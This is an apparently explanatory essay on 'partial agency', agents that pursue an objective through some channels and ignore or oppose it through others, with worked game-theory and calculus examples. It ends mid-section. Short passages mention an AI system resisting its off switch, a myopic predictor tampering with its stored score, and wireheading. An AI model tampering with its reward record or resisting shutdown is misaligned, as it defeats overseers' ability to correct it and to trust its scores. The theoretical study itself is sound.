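# Partial agency: systems that maximise an objective through one channel and minimise or ignore it through another

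## What is partial agency?

Partial agency means pursuing a goal through only some of the ways one can affect it. A person playing chess alone is a simple example. She picks White's moves to raise White's chance of winning, then picks Black's moves to lower it.

Economists and AI researchers usually describe an agent as acting to make one quantity as large as possible. This description is hard to apply to someone who plays both sides of a chess game and tries to win with each. If she were maximising White's chance of winning, she would have Black give away the queen, and if she were maximising Black's chance, she would have White blunder. Outside some special cases, no other single quantity fits her behaviour either.

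Milder cases are much more common. A pollster tries to make her poll accurate by matching it to the vote, but she does not try to swing the vote to match the poll, even though that would make the poll just as accurate.

### Channels and weights

An objective is a quantity, f, that an agent acts to raise. In the chess example, f is White's probability of winning. A channel is a route by which the agent's choices affect f. The solo player has two channels, White's moves (x) and Black's moves (y), so she controls both variables of f(x, y).

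Suppose White can attack or make a quiet move, and Black can answer either one badly or well. White's chances of winning are as follows.

| | Black answers badly | Black answers well |
|---|---|---|
| White attacks | 70% | 40% |
| White plays quietly | 55% | 50% |

Someone who wants White to win, and will use both colours to bring it about, attacks as White and then answers badly as Black, which gives White 70%. Someone who cares about White's moves but tosses a coin for Black's also attacks, because attacking averages 55% and the quiet move averages 52.5%. White then ends up with 70% or 40%, depending on the coin. The solo player knows that she will look for Black's best answer when she plays Black. Attacking would leave White with 40%, so she plays quietly and White gets 50%.

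These three people differed only in how they treated Black's moves, yet the solo player chose a different move for White. This happened because the value of attacking depends on Black's answer. Attacking gains 15 points against the bad answer and loses 10 against the good one. Such dependence is called interaction, and it causes most of the difficulty in describing agents like the solo player.

Chess moves come in whole units. Much of the theory deals with variables that change smoothly, such as the probability of attacking, or the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Each channel then has a slope, which says how fast f rises as one variable increases a little and the other stays put. Mathematicians write the two slopes as ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂y. Together they make up the gradient, which points in the direction of f's steepest rise. An agent that improves by small steps, as a neural network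 does in training, can follow the gradient uphill, or it can follow an altered version of it:

change in x = (step size) × w_x × ∂f/∂x

change in y = (step size) × w_y × ∂f/∂y

The numbers w_x and w_y are the channel weights. A weight of +1 means the agent pursues the objective through that channel, 0 means it ignores the channel, and −1 means it works against the objective through it.

| Weights (w_x, w_y) | What the agent does | Example |
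|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | Raises f through both channels | A shopkeeper sets prices and opening hours, both to raise profit |
| (+1, 0) | Raises f through x and ignores y | A pollster seeks the best estimate and disregards the effect of publishing it |
| (+1, −1) | Raises f through x and lowers it through y | A person plays chess alone |

Full agency is a weight of +1 on every channel. Partial agency is a weight of +1 on some channels and 0 or −1 on others. An agent with +1 on one variable and −1 on another is a max-min agent. (Weights of −1 on everything describe nothing new: such an agent is a full agent whose objective is −f.)

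Suppose f has a slope of 3 in the x direction and 2 in the y direction, and each agent takes a very small step of size s. The full agent moves by 3s in x and 2s in y, so f rises by about 3 × 3s + 2 × 2s = 13s. The agent that ignores y raises f by about 9s. The max-min agent raises f by about 9s through x and lowers it by about 4s through y, for a net rise of 5s. If the two slopes were swapped, its step would lower f by about 5s. So one cannot recognise a max-min agent by whether f goes up or down, because that depends on which slope is steeper.

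Not every agent that lowers f through some channel is a max-min agent. A shop that advertises and also raises its prices increases its sales with one decision and reduces them with the other, but it makes both decisions for the sake of profit, which is a single objective. The solo player, by contrast, picks a move for Black because it hurts White. If the position changed so that some other move hurt White more, she would switch to it.

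### Three words for it

The term comes from *Partial Agency* (2019), a forum post by Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents. He labelled the post "very rough intuitions". Demski had noticed that he and two colleagues were using different words for what seemed to be the same phenomenon. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, called it "myopia", Scott Garrabrant, by Demski's account, called it "stop-gradients", and Demski privately called it "directionality".

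A stop-gradient is an instruction to a learning algorithm to treat one input as fixed, so that the algorithm makes no adjustment for that input's effect on the result. In the notation above it sets w_y to 0. Demski's example is the Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player's strategy affects her payoff in two ways. It determines what she does, and, if the other players know her strategy, it also influences what they do. Let x stand for the strategy as she plays it and y for the strategy as the others expect it. If they know her well, y always equals x. The equilibrium condition nevertheless has her choose the best x while holding y still:

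x* = the x that maximises f(x, x*)

The strategy x* appears on both sides, so one has to look for a fixed point, which here is a strategy that remains a best choice once everybody expects it.

The game of chicken shows what this costs her. Two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Say that a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for the reverse, 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. In the symmetric equilibrium each driver goes straight 10% of the time and averages −0.1. But suppose that the other driver really does know her strategy and responds to it as well as he can. He will swerve whenever she goes straight more than 10% of the time. If she commits to going straight every time, he always swerves and she always gets 1. A driver who counts both routes to her payoff will make that commitment. One who ignores y treats his behaviour as a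 fact about the road. (Chicken also has lopsided equilibria in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves, but someone who ignores y has no means of steering toward the one that suits her.)

"Myopia" describes the same thing in terms of time. If a driver is trained over many rounds of chicken and rewarded for whatever does best within each round, the training discourages going straight recklessly often, because that loses money at first and makes money only later, once the other driver has learned to expect it. Demski thought this was a weird way to train anyone whose opponents will come to know her strategy. More patient agents can also exploit a myopic one by offering it a series of trades that each look good at the time but add up to a loss.

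Hubinger had a practical reason to want it anyway. He came to the idea from corrigibility, the readiness of an AI system to let people correct it or switch it off, which was the subject of his *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019). A myopic system in his sense considers only how best to answer the current question and ignores the long-term consequences. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Hubinger and a co-author later added a narrower term, "time-limited myopic", for agents that give later rewards no weight, and treated them as one instance of a broader class. Their standard example is a system that imitates a human. If it is time-limited myopic, it will never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later.

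The term "directionality" emphasises which of two mismatched things is changed to fit the other. People change their beliefs to fit the facts, but change the facts to fit their preferences. A measure of fit doesn't specify which side to change, since changing either can improve the fit, so something else has to determine the direction.

These three words describe slightly different sets of agents. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, pointed out that a system trained on questions with known answers might never give a worse answer today to make tomorrow's question easier, but might still, if it were capable enough, tamper with the stored record of today's score. Such a system is myopic but not directional, because it changes the target to fit its answer. Demski agreed and concluded that myopia is probably the weaker condition, since directionality implies myopia but not the reverse. In terms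 of channels, myopia puts a 0 on every route through later rounds, and directionality also requires a 0 on a route within the current round.

### A deliberately loose term

Demski coined the vague term "partial agency" so that people would not think he meant one of the better-defined ideas. He explained this some months later to a reader who complained that he could not work out what "myopia" was supposed to mean. Demski wanted to label a cluster of examples first and define the term later. The post became the first in a sequence of six, which he introduced as an attempt to "disassemble my concept of agency".

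Partial agency is a broad category. It includes an AI system that respects its off switch, even though resisting might serve its goal. It also includes agents that follow causal decision theory, which tells an agent to count only what its act would cause. Any agent that updates on what it learns in the ordinary way is another example, because it stops trying to influence whatever it already knows, even where a policy chosen beforehand would have done better.

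Full agency is hard to define. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) glosses it as "the negation of partial agency". Rohin Shah, another researcher, gave the most concrete description in a comment on the original post. In his description, an algorithm outside the universe simulates all of history with the agent in it, scores the result at the end, adjusts the agent and repeats until no adjustment helps. The resulting agent would not be short-sighted, and it would take full account of what other players believed about it. Demski roughly accepted this as what he meant. No learner inside the universe can train that way, and the ideal can fail even in theory. An agent that cares equally about every future reward, with no end date, may face two plans whose totals are both infinite, so it cannot choose the larger. Full agency is best understood as a direction in which an agent can go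 further, which may have no end point.

Researchers have tended to work either on removing barriers to full agency or on adding them. Those who want agents to cooperate with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma are trying to remove barriers, while those who want an AI system to leave its off switch alone are trying to add them. Demski had mostly worked on removing them. He assumed that agents drift toward full agency in the long run, and that this pressure would defeat attempts to engineer partial agency. He was unsettled that partial agency sometimes seems to be exactly right, as with beliefs, and that it is common in nature.

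He called the resulting puzzle the partial agency paradox. Partial agents are common, even though evolution, markets and machine learning all retain whatever scores best, and an agent that uses every channel should score at least as well as one that leaves some unused.

Demski also warned, near the end of the post, that the concept is "probably confused". One of his examples was wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal and stops pursuing what the signal was meant to track. An agent that declines to wirehead leaves a channel unused, but calling it partial for that reason seems perverse. He had a similar doubt about myopia, which one could regard as an ordinary preference about time.

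Whether an agent is partial depends on which function f one has in mind. If f measures the state of the world, seizing the reward signal doesn't increase f, so an agent that declines to seize it gives up nothing. If f is the signal itself, the same agent is passing up an enormous gain. Someone who cares only about today is a full agent with respect to today's reward and a partial one with respect to the lifetime total. "Partial" therefore describes an agent relative to a function and a list of channels. This makes the milder cases somewhat less puzzling, since in many of them the agent fully pursues another function.

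It is much less clear that the same move works for the solo chess player. The 2019 post is almost entirely about channels that an agent ignores, which have a weight of 0. Demski considered the opposed case, where a system raises f through x and lowers the same f through y, in a follow-up that October, while working through a story about a prediction machine. He wrote that such a system's behaviour corresponds to no coherent objective function and that it learns to fight with itself. He offered no proof and added that he did not particularly trust his reasoning.

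## Why can no single objective describe a max-min agent?

An example with two light switches is enough to prove Demski's claim. Let f be 1 when the switches match and 0 when they don't. One agent controls both switches, using the left one to raise f and the right one to lower it. It flips a switch whenever that would move f in the intended direction. Suppose both switches start up.

| Step | The agent flips | Left | Right | f |
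|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | up | up | 1 |
| 1 | the right switch, to lower f | up | down | 0 |
| 2 | the left switch, to raise f | down | down | 1 |
| 3 | the right switch, to lower f | down | up | 0 |
| 4 | the left switch, to raise f | up | up | 1 |

After four flips the agent is back where it began, and it will go round again. (If each flip costs something, it pays for as long as it runs.)

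Now suppose that some function U described this agent, in the weak sense that every flip raised U. It needn't look anything like f. Reading down the table gives

U(up, up) < U(up, down) < U(down, down) < U(down, up) < U(up, up)

so U(up, up) would have to be greater than itself. No number is, so there is no such function.

When two people play this game with coins, it is called matching pennies. One player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so each keeps switching in response to the other. This is puzzling only if we look for a single function that both players are maximising.

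Opposed aims don't always produce a loop. If f is the number of switches in the up position, the agent puts the left switch up and the right switch down, then stops, because the best position for each switch doesn't depend on the other's position. The agent has maximised a single objective, which adds 1 if the left switch is up and subtracts 1 if the right switch is up.

### Potential functions

U only had to rise with every flip. A stricter requirement is that the function rise by exactly as much as the agent gains. Game theorists call this a potential function, an idea from Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who introduced potential games in 1996. In a potential game, each player has their own payoff, but whenever a single player changes strategy, one shared function P changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. The players therefore behave as if they were all trying to increase P,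 even if they have no interest in each other's success.

Monderer and Shapley's players are separate people or firms, but we can apply their idea to one agent by treating each of its variables as a player. The variable the agent uses to raise f gets the payoff f, and the one it uses to lower f gets −f.

A potential works like altitude. A hiker who returns to her starting point has climbed as far as she has descended, so the gains around any closed loop must add up to zero. With the switches, each of the four flips gains 1, so the total is 4 rather than zero.

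The solo chess player also fails this test, but less badly. Suppose she starts from the quiet move and the bad answer, which give White 55%, and reconsiders one colour at a time. White gains 15 points by attacking, Black then gains 30 by answering well, and White gains 10 by going back to the quiet move. She stops there, because returning to the bad answer would lose Black 5 points. The changes round the loop add up to 15 + 30 + 10 − 5 = 50, so she has no potential function. But she never completes the loop. We can rank the four combinations in the order she reached them, with the quiet move and the good answer at the top, and every change she wants to make moves her up this ranking.

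So she has an objective in the weak sense that the switches rule out. Game theorists call such a function an ordinal potential, because only the order of its values matters. But changing one number in the table could take away even this objective. If the quiet move against the "bad" answer left White with 45% instead of 55%, that answer would become Black's better reply to the quiet move, and she would cycle through the same moves forever.

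Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, showed where the difference comes from by splitting games into components. In each component, only some of the players affect the payoffs. Sandholm proved that a game has a potential if and only if, in every component, those players have identical payoffs.

In the chess table, White's chance of winning averages 53.75%. Attacking adds 1.25 points and the quiet move subtracts 1.25. Black's bad answer adds 8.75 points and the good answer subtracts 8.75. The interaction, the only component that depends on both players' choices, adds 6.25 points when an attack meets the bad answer or a quiet move meets the good one, and subtracts 6.25 otherwise. White gains from the interaction exactly what Black loses, so their payoffs can be identical only if the interaction is zero.

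The interaction on its own is the same as the pair of switches. She goes in a loop when the interaction is larger than each colour's separate effect. Here Black's separate effect (8.75) is larger than the interaction (6.25), so the good answer is better against either move and Black never goes back. If the 55% becomes 45%, the interaction is larger than both separate effects and a loop appears.

### The condition for smooth variables

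When x and y change smoothly, the same test becomes a short calculation. Write f_x and f_y for the two slopes of f, and f_xy for the rate at which the slope in x changes as y increases. This last quantity is the interaction. A max-min agent that takes small steps moves in the direction (f_x, −f_y), so a potential P would need

P_x = f_x and P_y = −f_y

Differentiate the first equation with respect to y and the second with respect to x:

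P_xy = f_xy and P_yx = −f_xy

The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a function with continuous second derivatives, so P_xy = P_yx. That gives f_xy = −f_xy, which is true only if f_xy = 0. A max-min agent therefore has a potential only if its two variables don't interact anywhere.

For separate players the general rule goes back to Monderer and Shapley. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, states it for smooth payoffs u₁ and u₂: the game has a potential if and only if u₁ and u₂ have the same cross-derivative. The published rule stops there, and applying it to channel weights takes one further step. Put in w_x f and w_y f as the payoffs of the agent's two variables, and the rule becomes

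(w_x − w_y) f_xy = 0

An agent meets this condition if its weights are equal, in which case it is a full agent pursuing f, −f or nothing. Otherwise f_xy must be zero everywhere, so f is a sum of two separate parts, f = a(x) + b(y), and P = w_x a(x) + w_y b(y) is a potential. For a max-min agent, P = a(x) − b(y).

Suppose that f = a(x) + b(y) is all the money that passes through a shop's bank account, with a(x) coming in from sales and b(y) going out on rent. The owner raises f through sales and lowers it through rent, and both changes increase her profit, a − b. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a more abstract example, in which two players have exactly opposite interests in x² + y². One controls x and the other controls y, and x² − y² is a potential for both. Strict opposition therefore doesn't by itself rule out a common objective.

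The condition is also too strict, because an agent with weights of 2 and 1 fails it whenever x and y interact, even though that agent pursues f and only moves faster in x than in y. Monderer and Shapley dealt with such cases by allowing weighted potentials, which multiply each player's gains by that player's own positive number. A change of units can have the same effect as a change of weight. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) makes a related criticism of analysing games through their matrix of second derivatives, because that matrix depends on the choice of coordinates and has no geometric meaning of its own. Rescaling does not help the max-min agent meet the condition, because multiplying its weight of −1 by a positive number leaves it negative.

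An agent that ignores a channel is an intermediate case. With weights of 1 and 0, the condition again reduces to f_xy = 0. Otherwise, P would have to be flat in y while its slope in x changed with y, which is impossible. But as long as nothing else moves y, f never falls as this agent moves, whereas a max-min agent's own moves can lower f.

### Going in circles

The simplest smooth function in which x and y interact is f = xy. Its slope in x is y and its slope in y is x, so the max-min agent moves in the direction (y, −x).

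Start it at x = 1, y = 0. At that point f doesn't vary with x but rises with y, so the agent lowers y. Once y is negative, f rises as x falls, so the agent lowers x as well. When x in turn becomes negative, the way to lower f through the second variable is to raise y, and so on round. The squared distance from the origin is x² + y², and it changes at the rate

2x × y + 2y × (−x) = 0

The agent therefore circles the origin for ever at a distance of 1. It completes a lap every 2π units of time, and f swings between −1/2 and 1/2 twice on each lap. As with the switches, no function can rise all along a path that returns to its starting point. A full agent starting from the same place follows a curve on which xy grows without limit.

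Letcher and colleagues use the same game with the signs reversed, so the agent circles in the opposite direction. They point out that its motion obeys the equations physicists use for systems that conserve energy, with half of x² + y² as the energy. This single function describes much of the agent's behaviour, but it isn't an objective, just as the energy a planet conserves in its orbit isn't the planet's goal. They also conclude that, in this kind of learning generally, there is no way to measure progress without a single objective.

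An agent that moves in steps can't follow the circle exactly. With a step size of 0.1, the new squared distance is

(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

Each step adds 1% to the squared distance. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, and the agent has circled just over one and a half times. It spirals outward because it moves in straight steps while the circle curves. If the agent updates x first and then uses the new x to update y, it stays within about 3% of the original circle however long it runs. Letcher and colleagues designed a correction to the steps that damps out the circling.

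Whether the agent circles also depends on which variables it controls. Let u = x + y and v = x − y. Then xy = (u² − v²)/4, which has no term mixing u and v. An agent that raises this function through u and lowers it through v climbs the potential (u² + v²)/4, so it moves straight away from the origin. So whether a max-min agent has a single objective depends on its channels as well as on f.

### One setting for both variables

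Going round a loop on a plane takes two variables that can move separately. Suppose instead that a single number θ fixes both x and y, as when one knob turns two dials. The agent then adjusts θ at some rate g(θ), which adds together the weighted pulls from the two channels:

g(θ) = w_x × f_x × dx/dθ + w_y × f_y × dy/dθ

Every continuous function of one variable is the slope of some other function, so there is always a P whose slope is g. It makes no difference how strongly x and y interact or whether the weights have opposite signs. If f = xy and the knob keeps x equal to y, the two pulls cancel exactly. The agent never moves, and P is flat. (The knob has to have two ends. If θ is an angle that can turn all the way round, the agent can return to its starting point and the loop argument applies again.)

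The game of chicken shows how odd these objectives can be. Suppose both drivers run the same program, and θ is the probability that the program goes straight. A driver who goes straight with probability x against one who does so with probability y gets, on average,

f(x, y) = x − y − 10xy

Suppose the program's training gives x a weight of 1 and y a weight of 0, as the Nash equilibrium condition does. The slope in x is 1 − 10y, and since y is always equal to θ, training pushes θ at the rate 1 − 10θ. The potential is

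P(θ) = θ − 5θ²

which peaks at the symmetric equilibrium, θ = 0.1. The drivers' actual payoff is −10θ², which is highest if they never go straight at all. Training maximises P, which is an objective in the full sense, since its slope gives every adjustment. But P isn't what either driver is paid, and nobody designed the training to pursue it.

### A function that always rises

Demski asked in *Partial Agency* whether "optimizing a function" was too coarse a notion. It covers at least two things that can come apart. A potential tells the agent's story step by step, since its slope gives the direction and speed of every move. A function might also just happen to rise wherever the agent goes. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* sets out the mathematicians' names for these. A system that follows the slope of a function is a gradient system, and a function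 that never increases along a system's path is a Lyapunov function. (Turn it upside down and it never decreases.)

The function

f = −x²/2 + y²/2 + cxy

separates the two. Its interaction is c, so a max-min agent has no potential unless c is 0. The agent moves at the rates

dx/dt = −x + cy and dy/dt = −y − cx

The terms with c turn the agent around the origin, as before. The other terms pull it inward. Now look at −(x² + y²). It changes at the rate

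−2x(−x + cy) − 2y(−y − cx) = 2(x² + y²)

which is positive everywhere except at the origin. So −(x² + y²) rises along every path, and the agent spirals in and comes to rest where this function is highest.

It is reasonable to say that such an agent behaves as though it wanted to reach the origin. But −(x² + y²) doesn't determine the agent's path, because it doesn't contain c. With c = 0.1, the agent takes a nearly straight line to the origin. With c = 10, it circles the origin more than one and a half times while covering the first 63% of the distance. −(x² + y²) increases along both paths. It also has no special connection with f, which is 0 at the origin and takes both higher and lower values nearby.

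Changing how distances are measured can restore the link between slope and movement. *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function* (2012) proves that if a function changes strictly whenever a system moves, the system follows that function's steepest slope under a suitable rule for measuring lengths and angles at each point. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, extended this to systems with infinitely many dimensions. The result applies to the spiralling agent. But the agents with c = 0.1 and c = 10 take different directions up the same function, so the rule has to depend on c and supply the information missing from the objective.

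The function −(x² + y²) is no use for an agent that jumps. If x and y can only be 1 or −1, the squared terms in f cancel, so f is c when the signs match and −c when they differ. When c is positive, this is the pair of switches, and the agent cycles forever through four points at which −(x² + y²) has the same value.

*Ordinal potentials in smooth games* gives a more general reason. An ordinal potential must rise whenever one player alone makes a change that improves their payoff, whatever the size of the improvement. The paper proves that this is possible only if, at any equilibrium away from the edges, each pair of players are either strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Players are complements if an increase by either gives the other reason to increase too, and substitutes if it gives the other reason to decrease. A max-min agent's variables fit neither case. If f_xy is positive,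 for example, a higher y gives the agent reason to raise x, while a higher x gives it reason to lower y. When the agent's variables are treated as players with payoffs f and −f, the theorem therefore rules out even an ordinal potential wherever f_xy is nonzero at such an equilibrium. It doesn't rule out the chess player's ranking, because her equilibrium is in a corner of her table.

For games with finitely many strategies, it is partly true that every max-min agent has an objective with some circling added, as the spiral might suggest. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) describes a method from 2011 that divides any such game into a part in which the players' interests agree completely and a part in which they conflict completely. The chess table can also be divided this way, into the separate effects of the two colours and their interaction.

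In smooth games, splitting the matrix of second derivatives does not generally isolate an objective. Letcher and colleagues split it into a symmetric half, which belongs to potential games, and an antisymmetric half, which belongs to games that circle. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* and *A geometric decomposition of finite games* both point out that in general no pair of games corresponds to the two halves. For f = x²y, the symmetric half would need a potential whose curvature in x is 2y, which requires an interaction between x and y. But the same half allows no such interaction. No function meets both conditions, so removing the antisymmetric half does not leave an objective.

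### Objectives over whole histories

All of these functions depend on the agent's current state. It is much easier to find a function that depends on the agent's whole history. For example, the agent with the two switches perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of flips it makes and 0 to every other sequence. The loop argument does not apply here, because a history never repeats. Both switches are up at the start and again after four flips, but the history is different each time. Even the number of flips would work as the objective, since it rises with each flip.

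AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any behaviour is consistent with a coherent utility function, because the function could rate what the agent did above every alternative. The page credits Rohin Shah with discussing this point, which he used to argue that maximising expected utility does not by itself mean a system is pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which also maximises some utility function.

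*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts also argues that coherence creates some pressure toward goal-directed behaviour. Both critics accept that a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour, but they disagree with Shah about what kinds of agent are likely to exist.

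A function fitted in this way is useless as a description of the max-min agent, because we have to watch the agent before we can write the function down. Suppose an electrician rewires the switches so that f is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Anyone who knows f and the two channel weights can work out that, with both switches up, the agent will now flip the left one first and go through the same four positions in the opposite order. The history function from before the rewiring gives this new sequence a score of 0, as it does every sequence except the old one, which the agent no longer has any reason to follow.

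## Is it one incoherent agent or several coherent ones?

Suppose two people work the switches. Left controls the left switch and receives a payoff of f, while Right controls the right switch and receives −f. Each has a coherent objective and pursues it around the whole loop.

We can split the solo chess player in the same way, into a White player and a Black player who are as coherent as any two people playing each other. The split might only be a convenient description, or it might reflect something real about how the agent behaves.

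### What opposed players settle on

Whoever sets their switch second, after seeing the other's, determines f. If Left goes first, Right makes the switches differ and f is 0. If Right goes first, Left makes them match and f is 1.

Randomising removes this advantage. Let Left put her switch up with probability p, and let Right put his up with probability q. The average value of f is the chance that the switches match:

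E[f] = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose Left announces that she will go up 60% of the time. Right then goes down every time, and the switches match only 40% of the time. If she announces 50%, the switches match half the time whatever he does. Right can protect himself in the same way, so each player mixes 50/50 and the average of f is 1/2.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has such a solution. If two players have exactly opposed payoffs and finitely many options, and both may randomise, then

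max over p of (min over q of E[f]) = min over q of (max over p of E[f])

The left side is the most that the player raising f can guarantee when her opponent knows her probabilities. The right side is the least her opponent can hold her to when she knows his probabilities. By the minimax theorem the two sides are equal, and game theorists call this number the value of the game.

In the chess table, the quiet move and the good answer are each best against the other, so the game has a value of 50% without any randomising. In the altered table, where the quiet move against the bad answer gives White 45%, the solo player kept cycling. That game also has a value, with White winning about 48.6% of the time when White attacks one time in seven and Black answers badly two times in seven.

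So a max-min agent with finitely many options always has a possible resting place, even when it has no objective. It may never get there. The formula for the switches can be rearranged as

E[f] = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

which is the function xy with its centre moved and its scale doubled. An agent that adjusts both probabilities smoothly will circle the 50/50 point, if it starts close enough not to hit 0 or 1. Its average over a complete lap is still p = q = 1/2, with f averaging 1/2.

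This solution is also hard to apply to a single agent, because Left's coin protects her only if Right can't see how it lands before he moves. Two people can hide their coins from each other, but one agent that controls both switches usually knows how it has set each of them. If it looks at the left switch before setting the right one, f is 0 every time. The 50/50 solution describes a single agent only if something keeps its two halves from seeing each other's choices. The solo chess player doesn't need such a barrier, because chess players move in turn with the whole board in view.

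### What ignoring a route costs

The 50/50 solution is also a Nash equilibrium. On Demski's reading, each player in a Nash equilibrium optimises through what her strategy does and ignores what it leads others to expect. With the switches, Left loses nothing by ignoring what her strategy leads Right to expect. If she takes account of Right's knowledge, she can expect the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest at p = 1/2, the strategy she already had. The minimax theorem extends this result to every finite two-player zero-sum game, so a player in such a game gains nothing by announcing a strategy and letting her opponent respond.

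In chicken, the drivers also share an interest in not crashing. Suppose one driver expects the other to go straight with probability y.

- Going straight earns her 1 if he swerves and −10 if they crash, which averages (1 − y) − 10y, or 1 − 11y.
- Swerving earns her 0 if he swerves too and −1 if he doesn't, which averages −y.

These are equal at y = 0.1, which is where the symmetric equilibrium's 10% and its payoff of −0.1 come from.

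If he knows her probability x of going straight and responds to it, her expected payoff is −1 − 9x when x is below 0.1, because he goes straight, and x when x is above 0.1, because he swerves. Her payoff therefore jumps from about −1.9 to 0.1 as x passes 0.1, then rises to 1 when she always goes straight. The equilibrium is at x = 0.1, just before her payoff starts to rise. She stays there because, with his probability of going straight held fixed at 10%, going straight more often doesn't change her expected payoff.

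Committing to go straight works for only one driver at a time. If both commit before either learns that the other has, they crash and get −10 each.

Splitting the agent into players helps less here than it did with the switches. The two drivers are separate people, but the partial agency is inside one of them, who ignores a channel that affects her own payoff. If we assign that channel to an imaginary player, its weight of 0 makes the player's payoff 0 whatever happens. That player is indifferent between all outcomes, so adding it does little to explain the driver's behaviour.

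### A list of weights for each decision

Later in the *Partial Agency* sequence, Demski tried to work out what such agents have in place of an objective. He considered an agent that makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards. A generalised objective assigns every decision its own list of weights. The weight f_n(i) is how much the agent cares about reward i when it makes decision n. (These weights are not the quantity f, despite the letter.)

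An ordinary agent uses the same list of weights for every decision. An agent with what Demski called absolute myopia gives each decision's own reward a weight of 1 and all other rewards a weight of 0 when making that decision. The simplest max-min agent has two decisions and one reward, with weights f₁(1) = +1 and f₂(1) = −1.

Demski suggested calling a generalised objective myopic if it isn't dynamically consistent, meaning that f_n(i) can't be reduced to a function of i alone. What the agent wants from a later choice then changes by the time it makes that choice. While choosing White's move, the solo chess player wants her next move for Black to be a blunder, but when she comes to choose Black's move, she tries to avoid one.

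Impatience can have the same effect. Suppose someone values a reward at its dollar amount divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. She must choose between $10 on day 10 and $15 on day 11. On day 0 these are worth $0.91 and $1.25 to her, so she plans to wait for the $15. On day 10 they are worth $10 and $7.50, so she takes the $10.

Someone who instead multiplies by 0.9 for every day of delay will stick to her plan, because the $15 always counts for 1.35 times as much as the $10. She also fails Demski's test if it is read literally, since her weight 0.9^(i−n) still contains n. But multiplying every weight in decision n's list by 0.9^n leaves 0.9^i and changes none of her choices. The test is sensible if each decision may have its own positive scale, as each player does in a weighted potential game. Rescaling still doesn't make the max-min agent pass the test, just as it didn't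 help with weighted potential games.

The weights alone don't determine what the agent will do. The solo player's best move for White depends on how she will answer it as Black, so Demski also needed an idea of equilibrium. He was reluctant to treat the whole series of decisions as one game that is in equilibrium from the start, because an agent has to learn what situation it is in. He tentatively suggested that, from some point on, each decision should be roughly in equilibrium with the rest, taking the earlier ones as given.

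Some agents don't fit the scheme, such as one that cares about its average reward over an endless future. It has no suitable list, because any single reward's share of the average is zero. The scheme also can't stop a predictor from choosing among forecasts that would each come true, because each would get a perfect score on the current question.

### Refusing improvements

Demski's other definition, which uses no weights, is that a myopic agent is one that refuses certain Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes something better and nothing worse, by the standards of whoever is being considered.

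A consultant is writing two reports that will be scored separately. While working on either one, she can write notes that lower that report's score by 1 point and raise the other's by 5. With absolute myopia, she never writes the notes, because they lower the score of the report she is working on. If she wrote them both times, each score would rise by 4.

An agent that takes every Pareto improvement acts as though it had one fixed set of weights, at least if it can randomise between plans. Demski thought the definition broad but unsatisfying. It describes what a myopic agent fails to do, but not what the agent is trying to do. Generalised objectives were appealing because they described that aim.

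The test also misses the max-min agent. Left judges each change by its payoff, f, and Right by its payoff, −f. Any change in f makes one of them worse off, so there are no Pareto improvements for the agent to refuse, and it passes. The fixed weights exist too, but they are useless because equal weights on f and −f add up to zero in every position, so any behaviour maximises the sum.

An agent that simply wants f to be low is consistent. But if we judged changes by f alone, everything it did would count as a refusal, just like every use of the right switch to lower f.

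### Four cents a lap

If each flip costs the agent one cent, it loses four cents every lap and gains nothing. Economists and philosophers call an arrangement that extracts money this way a money pump.

Left and Right both want to avoid the fee. They could toss a coin once to decide whether the switches should match, set them accordingly and leave them alone. On average f would still be 1/2, as it is over a lap, but they would pay for at most one flip. That is a Pareto improvement, so the second definition does classify the agent as incoherent when there is a fee. But it does so because of the wasted fees, and Left and Right are in conflict even when flipping is free.

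Money pumps are the basis of an influential argument that capable agents will have a single objective. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets it out as follows:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
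3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Expected utility is the average of a numerical score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the argument works, max-min agents should be temporary, because an agent that keeps losing four cents a lap will eventually notice and change, or somebody will replace it.

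But an agent can stop losing money without acquiring a single objective. Suppose it knows that it will get four chances to flip a switch, alternating between right and left and starting with the right, and that only the final position counts. The last chance is for the left switch, and the agent will use it to make the switches match if they don't already. Flipping the right switch earlier achieves nothing and costs two cents, one to flip and one to undo it. So the agent leaves both switches up and pays nothing. With three chances, the last one is for the right switch, so the agent pays for one flip and ends with the switches different.

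This agent still uses one switch to raise f and the other to lower it. It has only added foresight and a dislike of fees. Its escape depends on the setup. If f counts at every moment, a flip gives the agent some time in the preferred position, which may well be worth a cent. And if the chances to flip never run out, the agent can't reason backwards from the last one.

### What the theorems cover

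Thornley objects to the first step of the argument. He examines the theorems people cite for it and finds that none supports it.

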